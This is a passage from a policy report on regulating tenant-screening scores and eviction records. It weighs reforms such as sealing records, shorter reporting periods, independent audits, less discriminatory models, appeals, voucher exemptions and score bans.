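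Laws on automated decisions have made less progress. When the Louis settlement became final, ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reported that most state proposals had failed for lack of support. But Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk AI to guard against discrimination in decisions about housing, among other areas, and gave people a right to reasons and an appeal. Under pressure to narrow the law, lawmakers postponed it in 2025, before it took effect, so these requirements may change.

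States have done more to regulate eviction records. California keeps case files closed from the start and generally opens them only if the landlord wins. Colorado withholds them until a court orders the tenant out. Since May 2025, Massachusetts has let tenants ask a court to seal some records. New York instead forbids landlords to refuse to rent to someone because of a past eviction case.

State laws that limit what courts release or what landlords consider may be easier to defend in court than limits on what screening companies report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act overrides some state laws about the contents of reports, and courts and regulators disagree about how many. States have more freedom to set rules for their own court records and for landlords' screening decisions.

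### The proposed reforms

The main proposals address different problems, so a state could combine several of them.

| Reform | What it would fix | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only judgments | Penalties for dismissed and settled cases | Landlords lose evidence of some real debts |
| Shorten reporting periods | Refusals over old cases | Landlords see less of an applicant's history |
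| Seal records at filing | Data companies' copying of new cases | Landlords may rely more on credit, deposits or stereotypes |
| Require independent validation | Scores with no public evidence behind them | Audits cost money and involve trade secrets |
| Search for less discriminatory models | Racial gaps that add little accuracy | Vendors need data on race |
| Give reasons and an appeal | Mistaken matches and missing context | Staff time and days of lost rent |
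| Exempt voucher holders | Scores that ignore the subsidy | Tenants can still fail to pay their own share |
| Ban scores | Hidden formulas and excessive trust in them | Landlords go back to flat rules or instinct |

### Limiting the records

Advocates want landlords to consider only judgments and stop counting dismissed or settled cases against tenants. Based on national figures for 2007 to 2016, this would hide the records of about half the people whose households face a filing each year. It would also narrow the racial gap somewhat, because Black renters' cases are less likely to end in a judgment.

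Landlords can fairly object that many of the hidden cases involved real debts, as the Midwestern ledgers suggest. The reform might also lead landlords who now drop a case once the tenant pays to seek a judgment instead, because only judgments would appear on a report.

A shorter reporting period would help people who have recovered from a bad year. If eviction cases occur at a steady rate, cutting the limit from seven years to three would hide 57 percent of the cases now reportable. How much landlords would lose depends on how quickly an old case stops predicting missed rent. Vendors could work this out by comparing tenants whose cases were two, four and six years old, but there appears to be no public study.

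When courts seal a case matters, because the Illinois results suggest that data companies keep most cases that are sealed after filing. Sealing at filing also protects tenants who win or settle, even if they never learn about or complete a petition. California's compromise, which opens the file if the landlord wins, would preserve more of the information landlords value. A sealing law should also give researchers access to the records, as the one in Illinois did, because they need them to tell whether the law works.

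Landlord groups argue that limits like these raise rents for everyone, and the research that two of these groups helped fund gives this some support. The Minneapolis experiment also weakens the advocates' case, because discrimination appeared to grow after the city restricted screening. Neither result rules out sealing eviction records, but both are reasons to start with dismissed and very old cases, where landlords lose the least.

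### Testing the scores

Independent validation would require a vendor to show an outside body that its score works before landlords use it. The test should report error rates separately for voucher holders and for each racial group.

An auditor can test a score under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates, without disclosing the methods that vendors say are trade secrets. The expense seems manageable for large companies. If an audit cost $500,000 and a vendor sold a million reports a year, the audit would add 50 cents to the cost of each report. For a small firm selling 20,000 reports, it would add $25, so a strict audit rule could leave the market to the biggest vendors unless small ones could share a tested model.

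A search for less discriminatory models would go a step further. The developer trains many versions with different inputs or different definitions of a bad tenant, keeps those that predict about equally well, and chooses the one with the smallest gap between groups. For example:

| Version of the model | AUC | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| All court records | 0.820 | 6 points |
| Judgments only | 0.817 | 4 points |
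| No court records | 0.790 | 3 points |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the tradeoff. Most developers would probably give up 0.003 of AUC to cut the gap by a third, but fewer would give up another 0.027 to cut it by one more point. A law would need to specify how large a loss developers must accept.

One proposed reform would require the vendor to search for a less discriminatory alternative first. Under the third step of the disparate impact test, the renter currently has to identify one without the vendor's data. The reform would shift that work to the vendor, the only party able to do it.

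Vendors looking for a less discriminatory model may not know applicants' race, as SafeRent didn't, but they could estimate it with the methods researchers use on court records. Some may also fear that choosing a model for its racial effects would expose them to claims of intentional discrimination, particularly under an administration that opposes disparate impact liability. Clear legal protection for vendors who run such a search would help.

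### Reasons, appeals and vouchers

In the Louis case, Louis and Douglas both had vouchers and both failed SafeRent's screening. Douglas was able to appeal and got her apartment, but Louis's landlord did not allow appeals. Two people are too few to show how well appeals work, but an appeal is the only reform listed here that can correct a mistake about one person while the home is still available.

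To appeal a refusal, an applicant needs a more specific reason than "low score." If the landlord cites a 2023 eviction case in Ohio, for example, an applicant who has never lived there can say so at once. Philadelphia already requires landlords to give written reasons and let applicants dispute them.

Landlords object to holding an apartment empty while an applicant disputes a screening report. Each week costs them about $350 in rent on a $1,500-a-month apartment, so giving screening companies two or three days to resolve a dispute would be fairer to landlords than the 30 days federal law allows. Landlords also worry that making exceptions for some applicants will lead to discrimination complaints, and putting the grounds for exceptions in writing would ease that worry.

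Exempting voucher holders from scores is the narrowest reform and has the clearest justification, because a score that leaves out the voucher gives a wrong estimate of the rent at risk. Landlords can object that some risk remains. Even with vouchers, Louis had to pay about 31 percent of her rent and Douglas 43 percent, and no voucher guarantees that a tenant will look after the home. A score built for voucher holders and tested on them could address both points, and the settlement allows one.

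### Banning scores

Advocates of a ban can argue that the other reforms depend on disclosure that vendors have resisted for years. Applicants can't contest a formula they can't see, and landlords tend to trust a rating more than the records behind it. If no vendor will submit to validation, a ban on rejecting applicants because of a score is easier to enforce than a long list of technical duties.

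Banning only the scores would still let landlords use eviction and credit records. A landlord could refuse everyone with a past filing, and TransUnion's figures suggest that its score makes fewer mistakes than that rule. Other landlords would go back to judging applicants by instinct, which is harder to audit than a formula. Banning only scores that haven't passed an independent test would avoid some of these problems and give vendors a reason to have their scores tested.
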